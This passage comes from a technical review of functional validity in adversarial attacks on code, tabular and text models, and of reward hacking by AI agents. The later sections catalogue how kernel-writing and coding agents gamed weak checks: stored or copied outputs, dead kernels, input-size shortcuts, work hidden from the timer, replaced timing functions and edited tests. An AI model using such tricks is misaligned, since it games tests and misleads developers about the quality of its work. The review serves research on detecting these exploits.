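Even renaming `items` to `values`, the harmless rewrite from the running example, preserves function only if no caller names the parameter. Python allows callers to do so, and a call such as `arrange(items=[3, 1, 2])` fails after the renaming. Tests that always call `arrange([3, 1, 2])` would not reveal the problem.

Whether such an edit counts as valid depends on how much of the surrounding code the tester considers. The developer who judged the 217 Python refactorings saw only the changed lines and a little context. When Oliveira and colleagues gave the same material to the language model GPT-5.2, it flagged all 64 changes the developer had flagged and another 133. In many of the additional cases, its explanation was that code elsewhere might rely on what had changed. The researchers don't count these as confirmed errors, since nobody had established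 that such code existed.

The tester can have a program analyse the code and permit an edit only where the assumptions hold, but this analysis can also be wrong. Gheyi and colleagues note that many refactoring tools test only some of the necessary conditions. Cohen's tool instead rejects some harmless renamings, because its syntax trees don't record in which part of a function a variable was declared. Rejecting a harmless edit takes away one of the agent's options, whereas permitting a harmful one can lead the tester to count broken code as a success.

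### Combining edits

A series of edits preserves function if each edit preserves the function of any program it is applied to, including one changed by earlier edits. Edits that are each safe on the original program can still break it when combined.

For example, in the original `arrange`, the agent can safely rename either `items` or `n` to `data`. If it renames both, the first line becomes `data = len(data)`, which again replaces the list with its length. Since the first renaming makes the second unsafe, the tester must recompute the permitted actions after every edit, because a list made at the start of the episode would allow both.

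Small failure rates also add up over an episode. If each edit failed independently at the rates that Gligoric and colleagues measured, ten edits would include at least one failure 13% of the time in Java and 54% of the time in C. Tolerances add up too. If each edit may shift a numerical result by up to 0.001, ten edits may shift it by up to 0.01.

Compilers offer a non-adversarial example. They improve programs through a series of steps called passes, each of which should preserve behaviour. In AutoPhase, which *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization* (2023) uses as a comparison, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the order of the passes and is rewarded for reducing the number of instructions. Its actions are therefore limited to changes that compiler developers consider safe. Yet *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (2024), which trains a language model to choose passes, introduces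 a separate tool to find lists of passes that crash the compiler or change what programs do, and uses it to check the best list for each program before that list becomes a training example.

Some recent adversarial work also checks its outputs instead of just assuming that the permitted edits preserve function. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) audits every final candidate before counting it as a success. The audit examines the syntax tree and a record of the edits without running the program. For instance, if the attack has reordered statements, the same statements must still be present, and any statement that appears to use a value must still come after the one that sets it.

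An audit like this can only catch mistakes in applying the rules, not in the rules themselves. For example, two consecutive statements that print "A" and "B" share no values, so the reordering rule alone would allow the agent to swap them. Running each version once would show that the modified program prints "BA" instead of "AB".

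## How is validity defined for text and for tables of data?

For tables, validity usually means that a changed record, such as a loan application, still obeys the rules of its domain. For text, such as a film review, it means that a reader still understands the same thing. These need a different definition of functional validity from code because a tester can't check them by running them, as with a rewritten sorting function.

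Many attacks on models of tables and text don't use reinforcement learning. Some follow the target model's gradients, and others search through candidate changes. Both aim to increase an objective function, a formula that scores each candidate as a reward would. If the objective leaves out validity, nothing steers the attack towards valid inputs.

### Rules for a record

A record is one row of a table, such as one loan application, and each column is a field. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on such data and describes the rules a changed record must obey. Some fields, such as date of birth or blood group, must stay the same. Each field also has a type and a range, so age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120, and employment status has to come from a set list. Other rules relate fields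 to each other. For example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt.

An attack can leave fixed fields unedited and move any out-of-range value to the nearest allowed one. Relations between fields are harder to preserve, because changing one field may require changing several others.

A record can obey every rule and still be useless as a test. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed". The new record is possible, but a lender would have good reason to reject it, so a model that now rejects it has made no mistake. The broken sorting function had the same problem, since the detector was right to report a defect. Attacks usually limit the size of the change to guard against this, but the limit works less well for tables than for images, because editing a single field can change the applicant's whole situation.

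### Turning a rule into a penalty

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) expresses each rule as a penalty that measures how far a record is from satisfying it. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give an example from credit scoring: the number of open accounts may not exceed the total number of accounts. The penalty is

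max(0, open − total)

Suppose an attack produces a loan record with 7 open accounts and 5 in total. The penalty is max(0, 7 − 5) = 2. It falls to 1 with 6 open accounts and to 0 with 5. With 4, the difference is −1 but the penalty stays at 0, so the attack gains nothing by going further below the total. A yes-or-no checker would reject the records with 7 and 6 open accounts alike, but the penalty is lower for the record with 6 because it is closer to being valid.

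Other rules translate in a similar way:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | The larger of 0 and a − b |
| a equals b | The difference between a and b, ignoring its sign |
| a is one of several allowed values | The distance from a to the nearest allowed value |
| Two rules must both hold | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | The smaller of their penalties |

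The attack then maximises the model's loss minus the sum of the penalties. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. This objective has the same form as the fixed-penalty reward S − λV, except that V is a distance instead of 0 or 1.

A plain sum of penalties can weight the rules very unevenly when they use different units. Suppose a loan may not exceed half the applicant's income, and the altered record asks for $20,300 on an income of $40,000. The record breaks this rule by 300 and the account rule by 2, so the account rule contributes less than 1% of the total penalty of 302. Reducing the loan by $3 lowers the sum more than fully correcting the accounts does.

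Now suppose the table gives money in thousands of dollars. The same excess counts as 0.3, the sum is 2.3, and the account rule makes up 87% of it. The applicant and the rules are the same, but correcting the loan now lowers the sum by only 0.3, so the attack may do best by leaving the loan rule broken.

Dividing each violation by the range of its field removes the effect of the units. If accounts range from 0 to 50 and loans from $0 to $40,000, a violation of 2 accounts becomes 0.04 and a violation of $300 becomes 0.0075. The larger value isn't necessarily the more important violation, since either one makes the record invalid. The penalties can guide a search, but a record is valid only if all of them are zero.

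### Constrained Adaptive Attack

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combines penalties with a final check of this kind. The attack begins with a gradient method, which repeatedly changes the record in the direction that raises the objective fastest and takes smaller steps when progress stalls. After each step, a repair operation recalculates any field that a rule defines exactly. For instance, if the attack raises the mortgage debt, the repair sets the total debt to the new sum.

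If the gradient method fails on a record, a slower evolutionary search keeps the best of many candidates and varies them. The penalties guide the search, but a result counts as a success only if it satisfies every rule, changes the model's answer and stays within a set distance of the original.

The researchers wrote the relations between fields by hand for four datasets: 10 for loans, 14 for web addresses, 30 for hospital patients and 360 for network traffic. For the loans, they took each field's range from the smallest and largest values in the training data rather than from knowledge of lending. A loan slightly larger than any in that data therefore counts as invalid, even if a lender would consider it.

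They attacked five models on each dataset. On the loan data, an earlier gradient method that used the same kind of penalties left the accuracy of all five unchanged, at 66.4% to 69.5%. The new gradient method reduced it to between 0.2% and 55.5%, and the full attack to between 0% and 53.6%, so the earlier method had missed valid inputs that the models misclassified. On the network data, the new gradient method also found no such inputs, but the evolutionary search found some for three of the five models.

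The repair operation mattered mainly for the loan data. The gradient method reduced one loan model's accuracy to 6.3% with repair but only to 30.4% without it. On the web-address and hospital data, the method worked about equally well either way.

### Rules mined from data

Writing rules by hand requires an expert in each new domain. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) instead use a program to mine rules from the training data by looking for combinations of values that almost never occur. In data on a bank's customers, for example, if the bank had never contacted a customer before, the result of the previous campaign is always "unknown". A mined rule can therefore forbid any other result for a customer with zero previous contacts. The program keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the cases break it, so that one faulty record doesn't cause it to discard a useful rule.

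CaFA first looks for a change that fools the model, respects types and ranges, and affects few fields. It then projects the result onto the mined rules, which means moving it to a nearby record that satisfies all of them. It does this with a solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of logical conditions, and changes as few further fields as it can. For the record with 7 open and 5 total accounts, the solver could lower the number of open accounts to 5 or raise the total to 7.

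Projection doesn't add up violations, so it avoids the problem of mismatched units, and it never accepts a broken rule in exchange for a larger model error. But it can undo the attack. If the model erred because of the 7 open accounts, lowering them to 5 may restore the correct answer. This was rarely a problem in one experiment on records of web pages, which used rules from an older mining method. Projection made all the altered records satisfy the rules, and it raised the share that both satisfied the rules and fooled the model from 77.7% to 87.6%.

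Satisfying mined rules is only useful if the rules are right. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this on the bank data in two ways. They counted how many genuine records satisfied all the mined rules. They also took records that satisfied all of them, changed each record to break one of four known rules, and counted how often the changed record violated a mined rule.

| Rule set | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Deliberate errors caught |
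|---|---|---|---|
| Older mining method | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| CaFA, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| CaFA, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| CaFA, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The chosen set of 5,000 rules wrongly rejects 11.7% of genuine records and misses a quarter of the deliberate errors. False rejections build up over many rules, as they do over many test inputs. If the rules failed independently, each would need to reject only 0.0025% of genuine records to produce the 11.7% total.

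The four known rules are also questionable. One requires every student to be single and at most 35, and 0.2% of the genuine records break it. Another requires everyone in an administrative job to have secondary as their education level. All the records satisfy this rule, but an administrator could surely have a university degree, so the rule may hold only for the people in this dataset.

Mined rules can also miss subtle relations. The researchers altered the records of 11 real phishing pages and tried to build a page that matched each result. Adding the mined rules gave no improvement over changing as few fields as possible. The rules included coarse facts, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but not the subtler ways that different proportions of links depend on each other. Eleven pages are too few to show how useful mining is in general.

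Nobody appears to have compared CaFA with Constrained Adaptive Attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues did compare CaFA with two older attacks designed for hand-written rules. When the targets were standard neural networks, CaFA produced more valid errors on all three datasets. But they gave every attack the same mined rules, so the result concerns the attacks and not the quality of the rules. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) looks for the smallest change that satisfies the rules and fools the model, and assumes that the attacker knows the rules. If a rule is missing, the change may break that rule.

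### Similarity scores for text

No program can observe what two versions of a review mean to a reader, so attacks on text use learned similarity scores instead. An encoder, a model trained on large amounts of text, turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, whatever their magnitude. An attack accepts a changed sentence if its score is above a threshold. TextFooler, a widely used attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms, requires a score of about 0.88.

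A modified sentence can score high for similarity even when its meaning has been reversed. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) gives an example using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses. Changing "This movie is so good" to "This movie is so bad" gave a similarity of 0.90, while changing "good" to "tasty" gave 0.89. A threshold of 0.88 accepts both changes, and no threshold could accept "tasty" while rejecting "bad".

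Herel and colleagues attribute this to how such encoders learn. Much of the training consists of predicting words or sentences from their surroundings. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar surroundings, so they end up with similar embeddings.

Their own encoder learns from texts that people labelled, for instance as positive or negative, and it gives 0.63 for "bad" and 0.95 for "tasty". The score for "tasty" is odd for a measure of meaning, because few people would call a film tasty. The encoder seems to measure something closer to whether the two sentences would get the same label. That suits an attack on a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but it would be less reassuring for a news report.

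### What human readers found

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed people original passages side by side with versions altered by TextFooler or an earlier attack. The judges rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers collected 10 ratings for each of 100 successful examples per combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the earlier attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

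The wording of the question put to human judges matters, because Morris and colleagues warn that people who are asked whether two passages are "similar" tend to say yes if most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed. In one of their examples, TextFooler changes a review's description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". The model's prediction switches from negative to positive, which is arguably correct.

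They then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98 and added a grammar checker. The ratings rose, but the attack succeeded far less often:

| Reviews | Rating before | Rating after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
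| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Removing the word threshold had the largest effect. Success on these datasets went back up to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Removing the grammar checker raised success by at most about one percentage point.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a harsher conclusion. They examined TextFooler and three other attacks on BERT, a language model. For each attack, they showed judges 100 replaced words within a short stretch of text and asked whether "the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment". Five people rated each replacement from 1 to 7. TextFooler had the highest average rating, 3.47, and the lowest was 1.85. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

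Most altered texts contain several replacements, and the researchers count a text as valid only if every replacement is valid. If each TextFooler replacement independently has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two replacements has a 5.8% chance (0.24²) of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Using the actual numbers of replacements, the researchers estimate that between 96% and 99% of the four attacks' successes are invalid.

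This estimate is uncertain because it assumes independence. If the valid replacements were all in the same texts, and each text had the same number of replacements, up to 24% of TextFooler's texts could be valid, though most of its successes would still be invalid. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is more likely to be too generous, because readers probably object more to several changes than to one.

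They also found a flaw in how TextFooler applied its sentence threshold. After each replacement, it compared the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small losses of similarity could add up. A similarity of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees, so three such steps in the same direction make 85 degrees, a similarity of about 0.09. When the researchers compared every version with the original at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

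*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested something different from earlier work, whether people still label altered text correctly, and found less damage. In the study, 378 people read a mix of unaltered reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks, and judged whether each was positive or negative. They correctly labeled 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals. The gap of 17 percentage points measures the damage better than the 28% error rate on altered reviews, because people also misread some originals. Accuracy varied widely by attack. It was 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly below the originals, but 55.4% for two others, little better than guessing.

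TextFooler can do badly on one measure and well on the other because a review can lose part of its meaning without changing its overall sentiment. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turns a film's "clever bits" into "clever smithereens". The phrase no longer makes sense, but the review is still lukewarm. If the tester only wants to know whether a model recognises negative reviews, keeping the label may be enough. Someone who alters a message and still wants its reader to act on the details would need the stricter definition.

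A better similarity score helps, but doesn't remove the need for human judges. Herel and colleagues had five people rate up to 100 altered texts for each combination of attack, encoder and dataset. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, TextFooler fooled the model on 90.5% of Yelp reviews, but its success rate fell to 7.2% when the researchers excluded texts whose meaning had changed. With their own encoder, the rates were 87.4% and 36.7%. They had trained part of that encoder on labelled Yelp reviews, which may have given it an advantage there. On tweets labelled as offensive or not, where it had no such training, the success rate after human checking was 30.7%, compared with 20.4% for the Universal Sentence Encoder.

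### Learned checks inside a reward

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, do use reinforcement learning. They train a language model to paraphrase sentences so that a second model misjudges their sentiment. The reward grows with the fall in the second model's confidence in the correct label, up to a maximum, but is 0 if the paraphrase fails any check. It is therefore a gate, and three of its checks are themselves learned models:

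- one estimates the probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original, which must be below 20%;
- an encoder's similarity score must be at least 0.8;
- another model must consider the paraphrase an acceptable sentence with a probability of at least 50%.

After trial and error, the researchers added two simpler rules. The paraphrase must be within 30 characters of the original's length, and it may not begin or end with a phrase such as "however" unless the original does.

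These checks can still pass a false statement. In one of their examples, the original sentence reports that net sales fell to 49.8 million euros from 59.9 million. The paraphrase, which they list as successful, is grammatical and keeps most of the words, but it breaks off early and gives the earlier figure as "EUR 59" instead of 59.9 million.

*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) also trains a paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning, but its reward measures mutual implication, or whether each text implies the other. It reports that embedding scores often miss what a sentence implies, and that using them as a reward leads to irrelevant paraphrases. By this definition, "so good" and "so bad" are clearly different, because neither implies the other. The shortened sales report also fails, since sales of 59.9 million euros don't imply sales of 59. In practice, though, the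 reward relies on a trained model to detect implication, and that model can make mistakes too.

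## What do agents exploit when the check is weak?

The most detailed evidence comes from agents that write GPU kernels, because several teams have published the exploits they found. Developers asked these agents for fast, correct code, so the agents were not adversarial. Most of the cases involve KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which an agent must write faster kernels to replace the operations of a program written in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library.

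The reward depends on comparing outputs and measuring runtime, and either can go wrong. A program may return the right output without a new kernel, or return a wrong output that the tests accept. It may also keep some of its work out of the measured runtime, or solve an easier task than the one it was given.

### Correct output without a new kernel

The simplest way to match the original program's output is to run that program. Baronio and colleagues saw this often in early experiments with small models. Some programs copied the PyTorch code or inherited the original's method. Others contained a faulty kernel and called PyTorch whenever the kernel raised an error. Under their reward of 0.3 plus the speedup, a copy that runs at the original's speed gets 1.3, while a genuine attempt at a new kernel gets 0 if it has one mistake.

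Tehrani and colleagues identified six categories of hack while training GPT-5, but they don't say how common each was. The last column below shows what each would look like if a programmer asked for a faster version of `arrange`.

| Category | Kernel program | Equivalent for `arrange` |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the original operation | Calls `arrange` |
| Identity kernel | Runs the original operation, then copies the result with a custom kernel | Calls `arrange` and copies the list it returns |
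| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | Adds 0 to every number, then calls `arrange` |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores its result | Sorts a copy with new code, discards it and calls `arrange` |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs | Puts the new code after a condition that is never true |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it | Defines a new sorting function but calls only `arrange` |

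All six versions of `arrange` are functionally valid because they return a correctly sorted list. Comparing outputs therefore can't reveal that they lack the improvement the programmer wanted.

A rule against one hack may lead to another. AutoTriton, a model that writes kernels in the language Triton, was trained with no reward for programs that lack the marker identifying a Triton kernel. A program can satisfy this rule by defining a kernel and never calling it. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found hacks in about 10% of AutoTriton's programs for single-operation tasks. The paper's own model, trained with a check that rejects programs in which no Triton kernel runs, had a rate of 1.7% on the same tasks. On tasks that chain several operations, its rate fell from about 20% to 3% during training. These figures probably leave out kernels that run but contribute nothing, because the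 check accepts them.

Liu and colleagues distinguish hacking from "lazy optimisation", where the kernel runs but speeds up something trivial. In one case, the model wrote a kernel for a summation that took 0.014% of the GPU's running time and left everything else to PyTorch. Such programs still earn a reward because they are correct and run at about the original's speed. On the chained tasks, 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs were correct and at least as fast as the original, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. Baronio and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their stronger model, which combined simple operations into one kernel and left expensive ones, such as convolutions, unchanged.

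### Wrong output that passes the tests

A broken kernel can also pass if the test inputs are too similar. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard tests use only values between 0 and 1, so the correct output is always the same as the input. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, report that GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns its input unchanged if the input has the size used in the tests. The program passed, with a reported speedup of 374x.

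The program runs a correct kernel for any other size, so a tester who varied only the size would find no fault. Negative inputs of the original size expose the fault. A sorting function could take a similar shortcut by returning every list of three numbers unchanged, and it would pass if all the test lists of that length were already in order.

Zhang and colleagues tested kernels from seven models on the standard inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The extra tests affected the results on 14% of the tasks. Some of these failures came from formulas that become inaccurate for certain values, rather than from shortcuts.

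A kernel can also pass by accident. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel, written by the company's agent, that requested 256 bytes more shared memory than the chip allows. The kernel read memory it had never set and returned garbage, yet it passed the tests with a reported speedup of 104.89. The task ended with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. With 16,384 fractions, the correct values were around 0.00006, and the test allowed an error of 0.001, so a kernel that returned only zeros would also have passed.

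Nothing in Wafer's account suggests that the agent planned this. The reward would be the same either way, so training would reinforce the mistake as strongly as a deliberate shortcut.

In an early version of KernelBench, the checker could leak the correct answer to the kernel it was testing. It ran the original first, and the new kernel could then receive the same block of memory for its output, with the original's result still in it. Baronio and colleagues point out that a kernel could therefore pass after computing only part of the output. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists kernels that computed nothing as a common hack.

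The tester could easily make the same mistake with `arrange`, which sorts its input list in place. `arrange` and the rewritten function each need their own copy of the list. If the checker runs `arrange` first and then gives the same list to the rewritten function, the list is already sorted, so a function that returns its input unchanged passes every test. Running the rewritten function first doesn't help, because both functions return the same list and the checker compares it with itself.

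### Work that the clock misses

Some programs do all the work and return the right answer, but make the clock stop early. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once. KernelBench recorded the time on the main stream before and after each program ran. In an early version of CUDA-L1, by Li and colleagues, the model learned to create extra streams and move work onto them. The clock then stopped when the main stream had finished, even if the others were still running.

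Of the 250 programs, 82 (32.8%) used this loophole without making the computation itself any faster, and the reported overall speedup was 18x. The final version of CUDA-L1, trained after Li and colleagues had found the problem, had an average speedup of 3.12x.

Another exploit delays the work instead of moving it. The program returns an object that stores the inputs and calculates the result only when the checker compares the outputs, after the timer has stopped. Li and colleagues credit GitHub users with finding it. More test inputs would not catch either exploit, because the outputs are correct.

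*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later kernel benchmark, gives the most detailed frequencies. Its automatic checks flagged 589 of the programs that agents submitted:

| Exploit | Programs | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with lower precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to untimed streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
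| All flagged programs | 589 | 14.5% |

In one of the rarer exploits, programs stopped calculating after they passed the first correctness check. Other programs replaced the timing functions so that the benchmark's own code reported a shorter time. The table counts only the exploits that the checks detected, so the true share may be higher.

In one unusual case, the program recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later. The kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so it produced the correct output during recording but was not recorded itself. During timing, the GPU replayed an empty sequence, which took almost no time.

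Some inflated speedups come from the researchers' choice of comparison. Zhang and colleagues note that KernelBench normally runs the original program without a GPU feature that speeds up matrix multiplication at slightly lower precision. A new program can look much faster just by switching it on. When they enabled the feature for the original too and excluded kernels that failed the extra tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. On the chained tasks, the fairer comparison alone reduced it from 1.67 to 0.88, and excluding the failed kernels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

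### An easier task

Each KernelBench task specifies parameters such as the batch size, the number of inputs the program processes together. Li and colleagues found that some programs reduced these values and ran faster because they did less work.

Lower precision is harder to classify, because it can be a legitimate optimisation in one task and a hack in another. An agent may calculate with 16-bit numbers where the task specifies 32-bit ones, then convert the result at the end. *SOL-ExecBench* allows this if the result stays within a tight tolerance, because some tasks don't need the full precision.

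An agent can look up stored outputs instead of calculating new ones. Li and colleagues saw programs pass within the tolerance by saving each result under the memory address of its input and returning that result when a new input arrived at the same address.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes an exploit that works even when the check allows no numerical error. The test software reused the same inputs, so a kernel could store the correct output from its first run and return it in later runs. The paper links this exploit to the agent's access to the whole codebase. GPT-5.5 had a similar advantage when it wrote the ReLU shortcut, because the standard prompt included the test inputs and their configuration.

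### Why weaker models may hack more

Baronio and colleagues argue that hacking typically appears when a task is too hard for the model. If the model can't write a correct kernel, a hack may be the only attempt that gets any reward. Their training method uses the group comparison described earlier, which weights each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's mean.

Suppose a group has eight attempts with rewards of 0 or 1, and only one attempt, a hack, gets a 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the hack gets a weight of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about 2.65. The seven failures each get −0.38. If four honest attempts also succeed, the mean rises to 0.625 and the standard deviation to 0.484. The hack's weight falls to about 0.77, and each honest success gets the same weight.

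So honest successes dilute the hack, but training still makes it more likely. To discourage it, honest attempts have to earn more than the hack does. Under Baronio and colleagues' actual reward, this depends on how fast the honest kernels are. Suppose a group contains four honest kernels, one copy of the original that earns 1.3, and three failures that earn 0:

| Speedup of the honest kernels | Reward for each | Weight of each honest kernel | Weight of the copy |
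|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.93 | −0.01 |

Training therefore favours copying over writing correct but slow kernels, until the model's own kernels are about twice as fast as the original. This may be why the stronger model still left compute-heavy operations to PyTorch.

The explanation is plausible, but Baronio and colleagues didn't test it separately. They switched to a larger model and also tightened their checks, and they don't report how often either model hacked. Capability alone doesn't prevent hacking, since GPT-5.5 produced the ReLU shortcut even though it was the fastest of the seven models Zhang and colleagues compared.

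Methods that help a model learn from rare successes can also strengthen a hack. Liu and colleagues compare each attempt's reward with the average of the others. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, instead of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 under the ordinary comparison, which includes the attempt in the average. The larger weight helps if the success is a legitimate kernel, but a hack that the checker misses gets the same increase.

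### What carries over to adversarial agents

None of these studies trained an adversarial agent, so the comparison rests on reasoning about the rewards rather than on experiments.

The weaknesses in the correctness checks carry over most directly. A broken sorting function can pass if the test inputs are narrow, the tolerances are loose, or the two versions share data. A gate then gives it the full reward if the detector's report changes. If the broken function is the only success in its group, group training would also give it the same large weight as a lone hacked kernel.

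Copying the original earns a kernel agent a reward of 1.3, but it earns the tester's agent nothing, because leaving the sorting function unchanged also leaves the report unchanged. The timing exploits have no direct equivalent either, because the detector reads the function without running it and the reward doesn't depend on speed. An agent could conceivably tamper with the checker if it can write arbitrary code and the checker runs that code in its own process, but not if it can only rename variables and reorder lines.

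The most important difference from kernel optimization is that an invalid edit may be the easiest way for an adversarial agent to succeed. Most mistakes in a kernel don't make it faster. A wrong sign, for example, usually gives a wrong answer at the same speed, and only mistakes that skip work or hide it improve the measured time. A defect detector, however, is meant to respond to bugs, so adding a bug is a direct way to change its report. Similarly, making a loan applicant unemployed or reversing the opinion in a film review can change a model's answer because the correct answer has changed.

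In the earlier example of ten random edits, about 0.54% of all attempts were valid successes and 89% broke the function. Suppose 90% of the broken functions change the report and the tests miss one break in ten. Then 0.89 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8% of all attempts, are broken functions that earn the full reward. They outnumber the valid successes by about 15 to 1. If exactly one attempt in a group of eight earns a reward, there is a 94% chance that its function is broken, and training gives that attempt the weight of 2.65.

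Broken successes are also harder to notice here than in kernel work. Wafer investigated its kernel because a 104-fold speedup looked wrong, and hardware limits how fast a kernel can be. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second, so a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. The tester has no comparable limit for changed reports. A 90% success rate could mean that the agent is breaking the functions or that the detector is that easy to fool.

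## How common is the exploitation of weak checks?

Published rates of reward hacking range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task and how the researchers count instances. None of the agents in these studies was adversarial in the sense used here. Most wrote programs or solved puzzles, so the rates measure how often agents exploit a weak checker when they have no target system to fool.

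### How researchers count exploits

Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a sorting function and shows it three test lists. The agent writes a function that recognises those three lists, returns stored answers for them and sorts nothing else. There are four common ways to detect this:

| Method | Does it catch the stored answers? | What it can miss | What it can wrongly count |
|---|---|---|---|
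| Compare visible with held-out tests | Yes, if the held-out lists are different | Shortcuts that also work on the held-out tests | Honest mistakes that only the held-out tests reveal |
| Look for edits to the test files | No, because the agent left them alone | Any exploit inside the program itself | Harmless edits |
| Ask a language model to judge the code | Probably | Exploits that look like ordinary code or mistakes | Unusual but correct code |
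| Use a task whose true answer a program can compute | Yes | Exploits in tasks with no such answer | Honest mistakes that the weak checker passes |

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a variant of the last method because human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable. It adds loopholes to an existing set of terminal and coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for these planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

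### Comparing the methods on the same programs

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) applied the first three methods to the same programs and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agents could read and edit the tests, but the researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous: their tests contradicted the problem statement or rejected some correct answers. In one problem, the task is to find any pair of numbers with a certain property. For one input, every pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass such a test without copying the answer.

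| Agent | Hacking on 145 clear problems | Heuristic solutions on clear problems | Hacking on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 0% | 2 |

A heuristic solution works for some inputs without solving the general problem. For example, one program tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count such programs separately from reward hacking. About four-fifths of Claude Code's heuristic solutions failed even the visible tests, so they would have earned no reward if passing those tests were required.

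The held-out tests did not reliably identify hacks. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks and three were heuristic solutions, but three were correct programs that ran too slowly and one didn't handle an unusual case. The tests also missed some hacks. Claude Code stored answers on three clear problems, and on at least two it stored so few that the program failed the visible tests too.

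A search for edited files found one case in which Gemini CLI removed the time limit from the testing script, although its program was correct anyway. In five other cases, Gemini CLI deleted the tests after passing them, apparently to tidy up.

GPT-5 did better as a judge, missing no known hack on the clear problems and wrongly flagging one program. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little to a model judge, but the programs GPT-5 assessed contained only about four hacks on clear problems. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four 6% of the time. The researchers also assumed, apart from some spot checks, that programs no method had flagged were honest, so a hack that every method missed would not appear in the results.

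A judge's false alarms matter most when hacking is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found hacking in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. The judge in that evaluation missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, it would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and raise about 35 false alarms. Without human review, the reported hacking rate would be about 6.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

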